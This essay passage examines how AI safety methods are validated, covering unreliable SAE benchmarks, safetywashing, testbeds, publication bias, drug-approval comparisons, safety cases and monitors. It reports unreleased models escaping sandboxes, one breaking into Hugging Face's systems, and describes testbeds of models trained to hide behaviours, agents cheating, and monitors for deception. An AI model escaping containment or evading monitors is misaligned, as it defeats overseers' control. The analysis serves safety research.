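In the audit, Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the spread of the five scores, s, to calculate how far apart the scores of two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise (about 3.93 × s).

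| Test (number of features used or deleted) | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes (5) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing (1) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR (10) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP (50) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another before a single run of each could distinguish them.

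Chanin also compared scores with a known truth, because a test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. He built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores tracked this match fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the features the SAEs were large enough to learn. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting of 10 features. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at 10 features but −0.64 at 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin then built a perfect SAE from the true features, and even at the usual setting it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR.

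For the last check, Chanin trained SAEs on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, and tested them repeatedly during training. A good score should rise as training proceeds. At a setting of 500 features, both SCR and TPP fell, so a researcher who trusted them would have preferred an SAE with hardly any training. Even at its usual setting, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs.

He then checked whether the tests could distinguish four variants of one design, training each variant three times from different random starts. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including some settings of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

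Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. Its scores are consistent and clearly separate very different SAEs, but it has trouble distinguishing variants of the same design, which are what researchers usually need to compare. Probing scores can also be too close to the maximum to show differences in quality. In the synthetic experiment, with 16 features, nearly every SAE detected individual features with over 99% accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Passing all three checks does not prove that a score is correct for a real language model, because the truth there is still unknown.

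SAE research advances by small improvements, which tests with these weaknesses can miss. If a new training method makes SAEs slightly better but the tests don't detect it, its inventor may well drop the method. The earlier finding that eight successive SAE designs brought no significant improvement in probing is compatible with real progress too small for the test to detect.

### SAEs with almost random features

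A negative control can show whether a high score means anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs alongside deliberately restricted versions. Some kept the feature directions fixed at random values, while others kept a random pattern for when each feature responds. The mildest restriction let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at least 0.8.

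If the standard scores reflected what an SAE had learned, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher than the crippled ones. The closest crippled SAEs scored 0.87 on automated description, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing test, so the crippled SAE kept about 86% of the ordinary one's advantage over guessing. The probing gap of 0.03 is also smaller than 0.035, the smallest difference that Chanin estimates a single run of the test can reliably detect.

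Calling the mildest version "random" overstates how constrained it was. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature it needs to represent. The rest of that SAE trained normally. Versions with completely fixed directions did much worse on reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85) and on editing facts (0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74), so those two scores depend partly on learning. Probing scores barely did, since an SAE with fixed random directions matched the ordinary one at 0.70 in one comparison. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will line up with any concept by luck.

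Korznikov and colleagues also tested reconstruction on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Reconstruction was the steadiest score in Chanin's audit, so a proxy can be precise and still be a poor measure of the outcome researchers care about.

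A proxy can also miss changes that matter. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Probing scores hardly depended on the amount of data. But for one design, the share of features that closely matched those of the SAE trained on the most data rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. An auditor who relies on individual features would want to know that most of them change with more data, even though matching that SAE does not make a feature true.

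Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. That is fair, but the findings also remove much of the evidence for SAEs. If almost random features get nearly the same scores, those scores were never strong evidence that SAEs had found a model's real concepts.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

Benchmarks that compare whole models have a related problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether supposed measures of safety mostly measure how capable a model is. They took 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks and put them on a common scale. For each model's capability score, they used the weighted sum that differed most between models (the first principal component), which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety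 benchmark.

Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of how well models satisfy human preferences, correlated with it at 0.79 and 0.62. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark and advertise the gain as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. They noted that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a useless benchmark can also have a low correlation.

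Later studies give a more mixed picture. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone AI agents are to unsafe choices, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, a popular measure of social bias, matched results on reasoning tests more closely than results on other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result companies publish for a new model.

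Some of these correlations depend heavily on which models researchers include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, one benchmark's correlation with a general knowledge test fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. Two safety benchmarks that seemed to trade off against each other had a correlation of −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around −0.64 runs from about −0.94 to 0.22, so the result was not good evidence of a trade-off. Such mistakes are easy to make when researchers compare results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and a review that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises found that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks used either for this purpose.

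These studies compare different models, while a method evaluation usually compares one model with and without the method. A benchmark score may track capability across models and still reflect a real safety improvement in a model whose capability has not changed. Correlations across patients do not validate a surrogate for the same reason. The risk of mistaking a capability gain for a safety gain is greatest for methods that involve further training, since they may raise the score just by making the model more capable. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the change in general ability as well as in safety.

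### What a poor proxy does to good and bad methods

A proxy can fail by being insensitive, so that working methods do not improve it, or by being flattering, so that useless methods do. Let s be the share of working methods that improve the proxy, and f the share of useless ones that do. The chances of passing are then

working method: s × power + (1 − s) × α
useless method: f × power + (1 − f) × α

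The table uses the same 1,000 methods as before, of which 250 work, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. For illustration, it sets s at 40% for an insensitive proxy and f at 40% for a flattering one.

| Proxy | Working methods that fail (of 250) | Useless methods that pass (of 750) | Chance that a method works after a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 37.5 | 6.6% | 84.2% |
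| Insensitive | 162.5 | 37.5 | 18.6% | 70.0% |
| Flattering | 50 | 262.5 | 9.3% | 43.2% |
| Both | 162.5 | 262.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% |

An insensitive proxy more than triples the number of working methods that fail. Larger samples barely help, for much the same reason that they can't fix a test that can't detect the effect. Even with perfect power and no false positives, 150 of the 250 working methods would fail. With a flattering proxy, larger samples let more useless methods through (300 instead of 262.5), because they make an irrelevant improvement easier to detect.

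The audit of agent-safety benchmarks contains a simple case of flattery. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A common score for such tasks, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A rule that calls every record unsafe catches them all, so if u is the share of records that are unsafe, its score is

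F1 = 2u / (1 + u)

The rule that flags every record had an F1 score of 0.69, which implies that about 53% of the records were unsafe. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, even though they could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A team that chose its monitor by F1 alone might therefore prefer one that flags every record over one of these five.

SAEs may have suffered from both errors in turn. When reconstruction was the main measure of progress, it made them look more successful than they were. The harmful-intent task that later counted against them may have missed their possible strength in discovery, although their weak results in later audits suggest that this only partly explains their poor performance.

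### Testbeds

A testbed for a safety method replaces the real problem with a similar one whose answer is known. Aerospace engineers do something similar when they test a part in a vacuum chamber or on a rig that shakes it, because they cannot launch a rocket for every change. Sheshadri and colleagues built a testbed by planting hidden behaviours in models for an auditor to find. To study whether honesty will carry over to questions nobody can check, researchers can train a model on questions a schoolchild could check and test it on questions only specialists can answer. To test a monitoring system, they can train a model to delete a file unnoticed and tell only a few colleagues, who then check whether the monitors caught it.

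A testbed with a known answer is of little use unless its problem is hard for the same reason as the real one. If researchers plant only short, simple triggers for misbehavior in a model, a program can find them by searching for short, simple patterns. A hidden goal that arose during ordinary training might have no such trigger. The debate experiments that hid a text from the judge raise the same concern, because people supervising a far more capable system may have all the relevant information but be unable to follow it.

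Results should also hold when details that ought not to matter are changed. When Chanin varied the design of his synthetic data within reasonable limits, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the best SAE design recovered 99.9% of the true features when all were equally common, but 43% when some were rare, as in real models. A team that had tested only equally common features might have concluded that the problem was solved.

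The nearest equivalent to validating a surrogate is to run many methods on two testbeds and see whether the methods that do well on one also do well on the other. Later, researchers can check whether either result predicted performance on the next model generation. With 12 methods and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87, which is too wide to be much use. With 150 methods, it would run from about 0.49 to 0.69. AI agents can already produce that many methods for a single problem, but the interval would be wider if most were variations on one idea, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Results for training methods also might not carry over to interpretability tools, just as a surrogate may fail for a drug with a new mechanism.

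Failing a testbed can be more informative than passing one. If the planted problem is easier than the real one in every important respect, a well-configured method that cannot solve it is unlikely to solve the real one, but a method that solves it may still fail on the real one. Researchers have to justify calling a testbed easier, though. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess, which could make them harder to audit, in some ways, than a model that had picked up a bad habit by accident. Getting the same result on several testbeds does not settle such questions if the testbeds all share a flaw. For example, if none of their models can recognise a test, the results are weak evidence of how a method would perform on a model that can.

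## What changes when no regulator approves the method?

A company must convince the FDA that a new drug works before selling it in the United States, but an AI laboratory can use a new safety method without anyone's permission, even if the method has never passed a test. A failed evaluation is therefore less likely to end work on a method than a failed trial is to end work on a drug. The laboratory can also drop a method without telling anyone why, so people outside it may never hear about the failure.

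### How approval makes a failed trial final

The FDA decides what counts as success for a drug. It has traditionally asked for two well-controlled trials that show a benefit. US law also requires developers to register most trials after phase 1 in a public database and name the main outcome, so a company can't easily switch to a more favorable one after seeing the data.

A drug that misses this standard usually earns nothing, because its developer isn't allowed to sell it. The developer can run another trial, and vilazodone reached the market despite five negative trials. But a US patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, and developers file long before phase 3. On the averages Sertkaya and colleagues reported, repeating phases 2 and 3 would cost about $110 million and take six of those years.

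The patent also discourages others from testing the drug again. A rival who suspects the trial used the wrong dose generally can't sell the compound without the owner's consent. Once the patent expires, the rival has less reason to pay for a trial, since other manufacturers could soon sell the same drug. A failed pivotal trial can therefore end a drug's development even when the evidence leaves a fair chance that the drug works.

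### Why 344 drugs failed

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*, by Hwang and colleagues, followed 640 new treatments that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008. By the end of 2015, the FDA had approved 230 of them, and regulators elsewhere had approved another 66. The other 344 (54%) had failed.

| Main reason for failure | Treatments | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
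| Too little benefit | 195 | 57% |
| Commercial or other strategic reasons | 74 | 22% |
| Safety | 59 | 17% |
| Unknown | 16 | 5% |

Some of the 195 treatments in the first row may have worked. Hwang and colleagues put a treatment there if, for example, its trial showed no statistically significant benefit over the comparator, so the group includes any working drug whose trial failed to detect its effect. If one in ten of the 195 worked, medicine lost about 20 useful treatments this way. The study can't show whether the real share is higher or lower.

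The commercial failures include treatments whose developers went bankrupt. Companies with revenue below $1 billion a year gave commercial reasons more often than larger ones, and the FDA approved 28% of the treatments they sponsored, compared with 42% for larger companies. The smaller companies may have had worse drugs, but they may also have been unable to afford a second pivotal trial. Many of the recorded reasons came from press releases, annual reports and calls with investors, and a company may prefer to give a commercial reason for abandoning a drug that had disappointing results.

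Journals published the pivotal results for 138 of the 344 failures (40%). They did so for 6 of the 74 treatments that failed for commercial reasons (8%) and 132 of the other 270 (49%). A drug whose developer ran out of money may deserve a second look more than one that showed no benefit, yet outsiders can learn less about it. Pfizer's GLP-1 project shows how valuable a drug abandoned for commercial reasons can be.

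Nobody keeps a list of AI safety methods comparable to the records kept on drugs. Commercial databases track drugs through development, so Hwang and colleagues could at least count the trials whose results went unpublished. Turner and colleagues could find negative antidepressant trials in the FDA's reviews, whether or not a journal had published them.

### Who decides about a safety method

The research team usually makes the first decision, as Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did when they deprioritised SAEs. Managers then decide which methods get staff and computing power, and which ones the company will rely on. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

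The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, whereas a drug company cannot rewrite the FDA's criteria when its product approaches them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was doing so, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also said it was tightening its safeguards, so the revision may well be an improvement.

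Outside the companies, funders have similar power. A university group whose grant runs out may have to stop work on a method even if its last experiment went well.

Researchers also take cues from one another, so one team's false negative can lead the whole field to abandon a method that works. Suppose each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, as before, and that the tests are independent. The table compares three ways a field might decide whether to keep a method.

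| How the field decides | Chance of dropping a working method | Chance of keeping a useless one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the first team's result | 20% | 5% |
| Three teams test it and the majority result stands | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Five teams test it and one pass is enough | 0.03% | 22.6% |

Waiting for three results reduces both errors, and it takes few extra resources when the evaluations are easy to run. The benefit depends on the teams not sharing the same flawed test, and on the later teams running their tests before they see the first team's result and decide not to bother.

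The DeepMind team's verdict did not end work on SAEs. Other groups reran the steering tests, and Peng and colleagues defended SAEs at a leading conference. Interest in interpretability in general also remained strong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that OpenAI considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for over $5 billion. But these examples come from people who carried on, and a student who chose another topic after reading the DeepMind report would have left no record, so the verdict's full effect on the field is unknown.

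### Revival without permission, and use without a test

Arad and colleagues thought the original steering benchmark had used the wrong SAE features, so they tried others. They didn't need a licence from the benchmark's creators or approval from a regulator, and the model and its SAEs were free to download. Jørgensen and Hansen then tested a different explanation for the failure. Failed drugs rarely get two independent reassessments like these.

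Outside researchers can retest a method only if they have access to the models and code it needs. They can retest an SAE on Gemma, but not a monitor that a company has built for its unreleased models. If the company drops the monitor and doesn't share the models and code, only its own staff can revive it. The company then has about as much control over the method's future as a patent holder has over a drug's, and it can keep that control for longer than the 20 years a patent lasts.

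A laboratory can also use a method before anyone has established how well it works. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in pre-release audits despite their known errors. It sensibly checked their suggestions with other techniques, but nobody outside the company had to agree that these checks were enough.

Some methods therefore get their hardest test in use. OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another model, still in training, exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

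OpenAI did not abandon sandboxing after these failures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. It describes added virtual machines, barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and wider monitoring. This was reasonable because an imperfect sandbox still blocks some escapes, and training without one would be more dangerous. A drug that failed seriously in use might also stay on the market with new restrictions, but a regulator would be involved in that decision.

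### Failures nobody has to report

No law requires a team to register the evaluation of a safety method, finish it or publish the result. Journals and conferences have little interest in a paper whose main finding is that a new idea performed worse than a linear probe, and machine-learning researchers have run a workshop series, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, for such results. It is hard to estimate how many negative results go unpublished, because there is no register to compare the published papers with.

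The drug figures give a rough idea of how much this could distort the record. In the running example of 1,000 methods, 237.5 pass their first test and 762.5 fail. If researchers published every pass but only 40% of the failures, the share that Hwang and colleagues found for drugs, readers would see 305 failures. Anyone who estimated a new method's chances from the published record would then start from a success rate of 44%, when the true rate was 24%.

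Unreported failures also waste work. If a method has failed sound tests by three different teams, its chance of working has fallen from 25% to 0.3%, but a fourth team that doesn't know about those tests will still start from 25%. If the three tests instead shared a fault, an outsider might have noticed it had the tests been reported.

However, selective publication strengthens one part of the case against SAEs. The DeepMind team was worried by how few convincing successes it could find. If researchers publish successes more readily than failures, the shortage is less likely to be due to successes going unreported, though it could still mean that few people had looked for them.

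Experiments run by AI agents offer a partial remedy, because software can record every attempt. Because a central evaluator had scored every submission, Chen and colleagues could report how many of their 1,601 methods involved cheating. A company could keep a similar log for its human researchers, though the company would still decide whether to publish the log.

### What the law regulates

The main AI laws regulate developers and their models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has special rules for general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A company that provides such a model must evaluate it, look for ways to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but the Act does not license individual safety methods.

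California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both laws and defines its scope by model. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, came closer to an approval system. As introduced in 2025, it would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI models and applications, which would have given developers some protection in court. A certifier might have examined the safety methods behind a model or application, but would not have approved those methods for use elsewhere.

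Future US rules may follow the same pattern. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's call for mandatory national regulation in which a developer's duties would depend on its model's capabilities. Such rules could raise demand for safety methods without establishing which ones work. They would also leave a team free to drop a method without disclosing the result.

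### From tests of models to safety cases

A safety case is the nearest thing AI has to an application for drug approval. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as an organised argument that a system is safe in a specific training or deployment setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* argued for using them in AI, as a form of self-regulation and as a tool for governments.

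On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

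The guidelines call for evidence about particular safety methods. Developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, and keep live monitors that catch most misaligned actions and can pause a training run. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

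In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz lists written dissents, audits, public disclosure after incidents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He considers these measures together far better than current practice, but not enough to show that a much more intelligent system is safe. The three people who must give approval all work for the company that wants to continue the training run.

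By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. These stages look a little like the phases of drug testing, but the model moves through them along with whatever combination of safeguards the reviewers accept.

### Outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will spend four months on four claims. One is that monitors could detect a model's reasoning if the model tried to undermine its developers, so checking that claim amounts to evaluating a safety method. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. That comes close to checking the evaluations' assay sensitivity, which few teams do for themselves.

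Under its terms, Apollo will also publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. By contrast, journals had published no pivotal results for most of the failed drugs that Hwang and colleagues studied. Transluce, however, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

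Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. The assessors may find a method's failures within the scope of their projects, but OpenAI had to agree to that scope.

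### Could a safety case approve a method?

A safety case can rest on a method's results. Researchers at AISI have sketched one based on debate. It would need evidence that debate rewards honest answers and that the trained model stays honest once people are using it. A developer could not rely on debate in its safety case if reviewers rejected that evidence. If they accepted it, other developers would probably copy the argument, which would amount to a kind of informal approval of debate.

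Common standards would make this more likely. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. In a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI said standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce them.

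A formal approval stage would have advantages. Developers and researchers would have to agree on what success means before the test, and a public register would show which methods had failed. A small team with a good method would know what evidence it needed to persuade a large company to adopt the method. If the same rules applied to all companies, those that paid for careful testing would also be at less of a disadvantage against those that didn't.

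It would also keep out many useless methods, provided the test measured the right thing. The table shows the same 1,000 methods under a rule like the FDA's traditional one, which requires a method to pass two tests. In the last row, both tests use the proxy from the previous section, which 40% of useless methods improve.

| Rule | Working methods approved (of 250) | Useless methods approved (of 750) |
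|---|---|---|
| One test, 80% power | 200 | 37.5 |
| Two tests, 80% power each | 160 | 1.9 |
| Two tests, 95% power each | 226 | 1.9 |
| Two tests, 80% power each, flattering proxy | 160 | 193 |

Requiring two passes at 80% power would exclude nearly all the useless methods but lose another 40 working ones. More powerful tests would recover those, and for many safety methods the extra examples are easy to get. But with the flattering proxy, fewer than half of the approved methods would work, and official approval would make people trust them more. I think this is the most serious objection to approving methods now, because researchers have validated so few of their proxies.

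A regulator could directly test the outcomes of some methods. OpenAI says its new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, and an inspector could check that with a stopwatch. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a monitor would catch a future model's deception.

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a problem can also be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. If a method never fails in 10,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures.

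Approval could also come too late. A process as long as a phase 3 programme would outlast several model generations, so the approved method might never have run on the models in use by then. Approval would have to lapse when the models changed enough, and each renewal would cost money. If only the largest companies could afford to renew, methods from smaller groups could disappear for commercial reasons, as many drugs have.

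Testing each method separately can also undervalue one that is useful in combination with others. Suppose an existing monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and a new one catches 60%. The new monitor would fail a test that required it to beat the old one. But if the two monitors miss actions independently, using both reduces the share of missed actions from 10% to 4%. If the new monitor catches only actions that the old one already catches, it adds nothing. A safety case can account for this difference because it assesses the safeguards together, while a regulator that approved methods one at a time could easily miss it.

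Whoever writes a safety case sets out to argue that a system is safe, and *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that this may encourage motivated reasoning. A developer could try five monitors and cite only the one that passed. Reviewers could guard against this by requiring the developer to register every evaluation it might cite before running it, and to disclose all the results. That would bring some of the discipline of drug approval to method evaluations, while leaving a team free to retry a method that failed.
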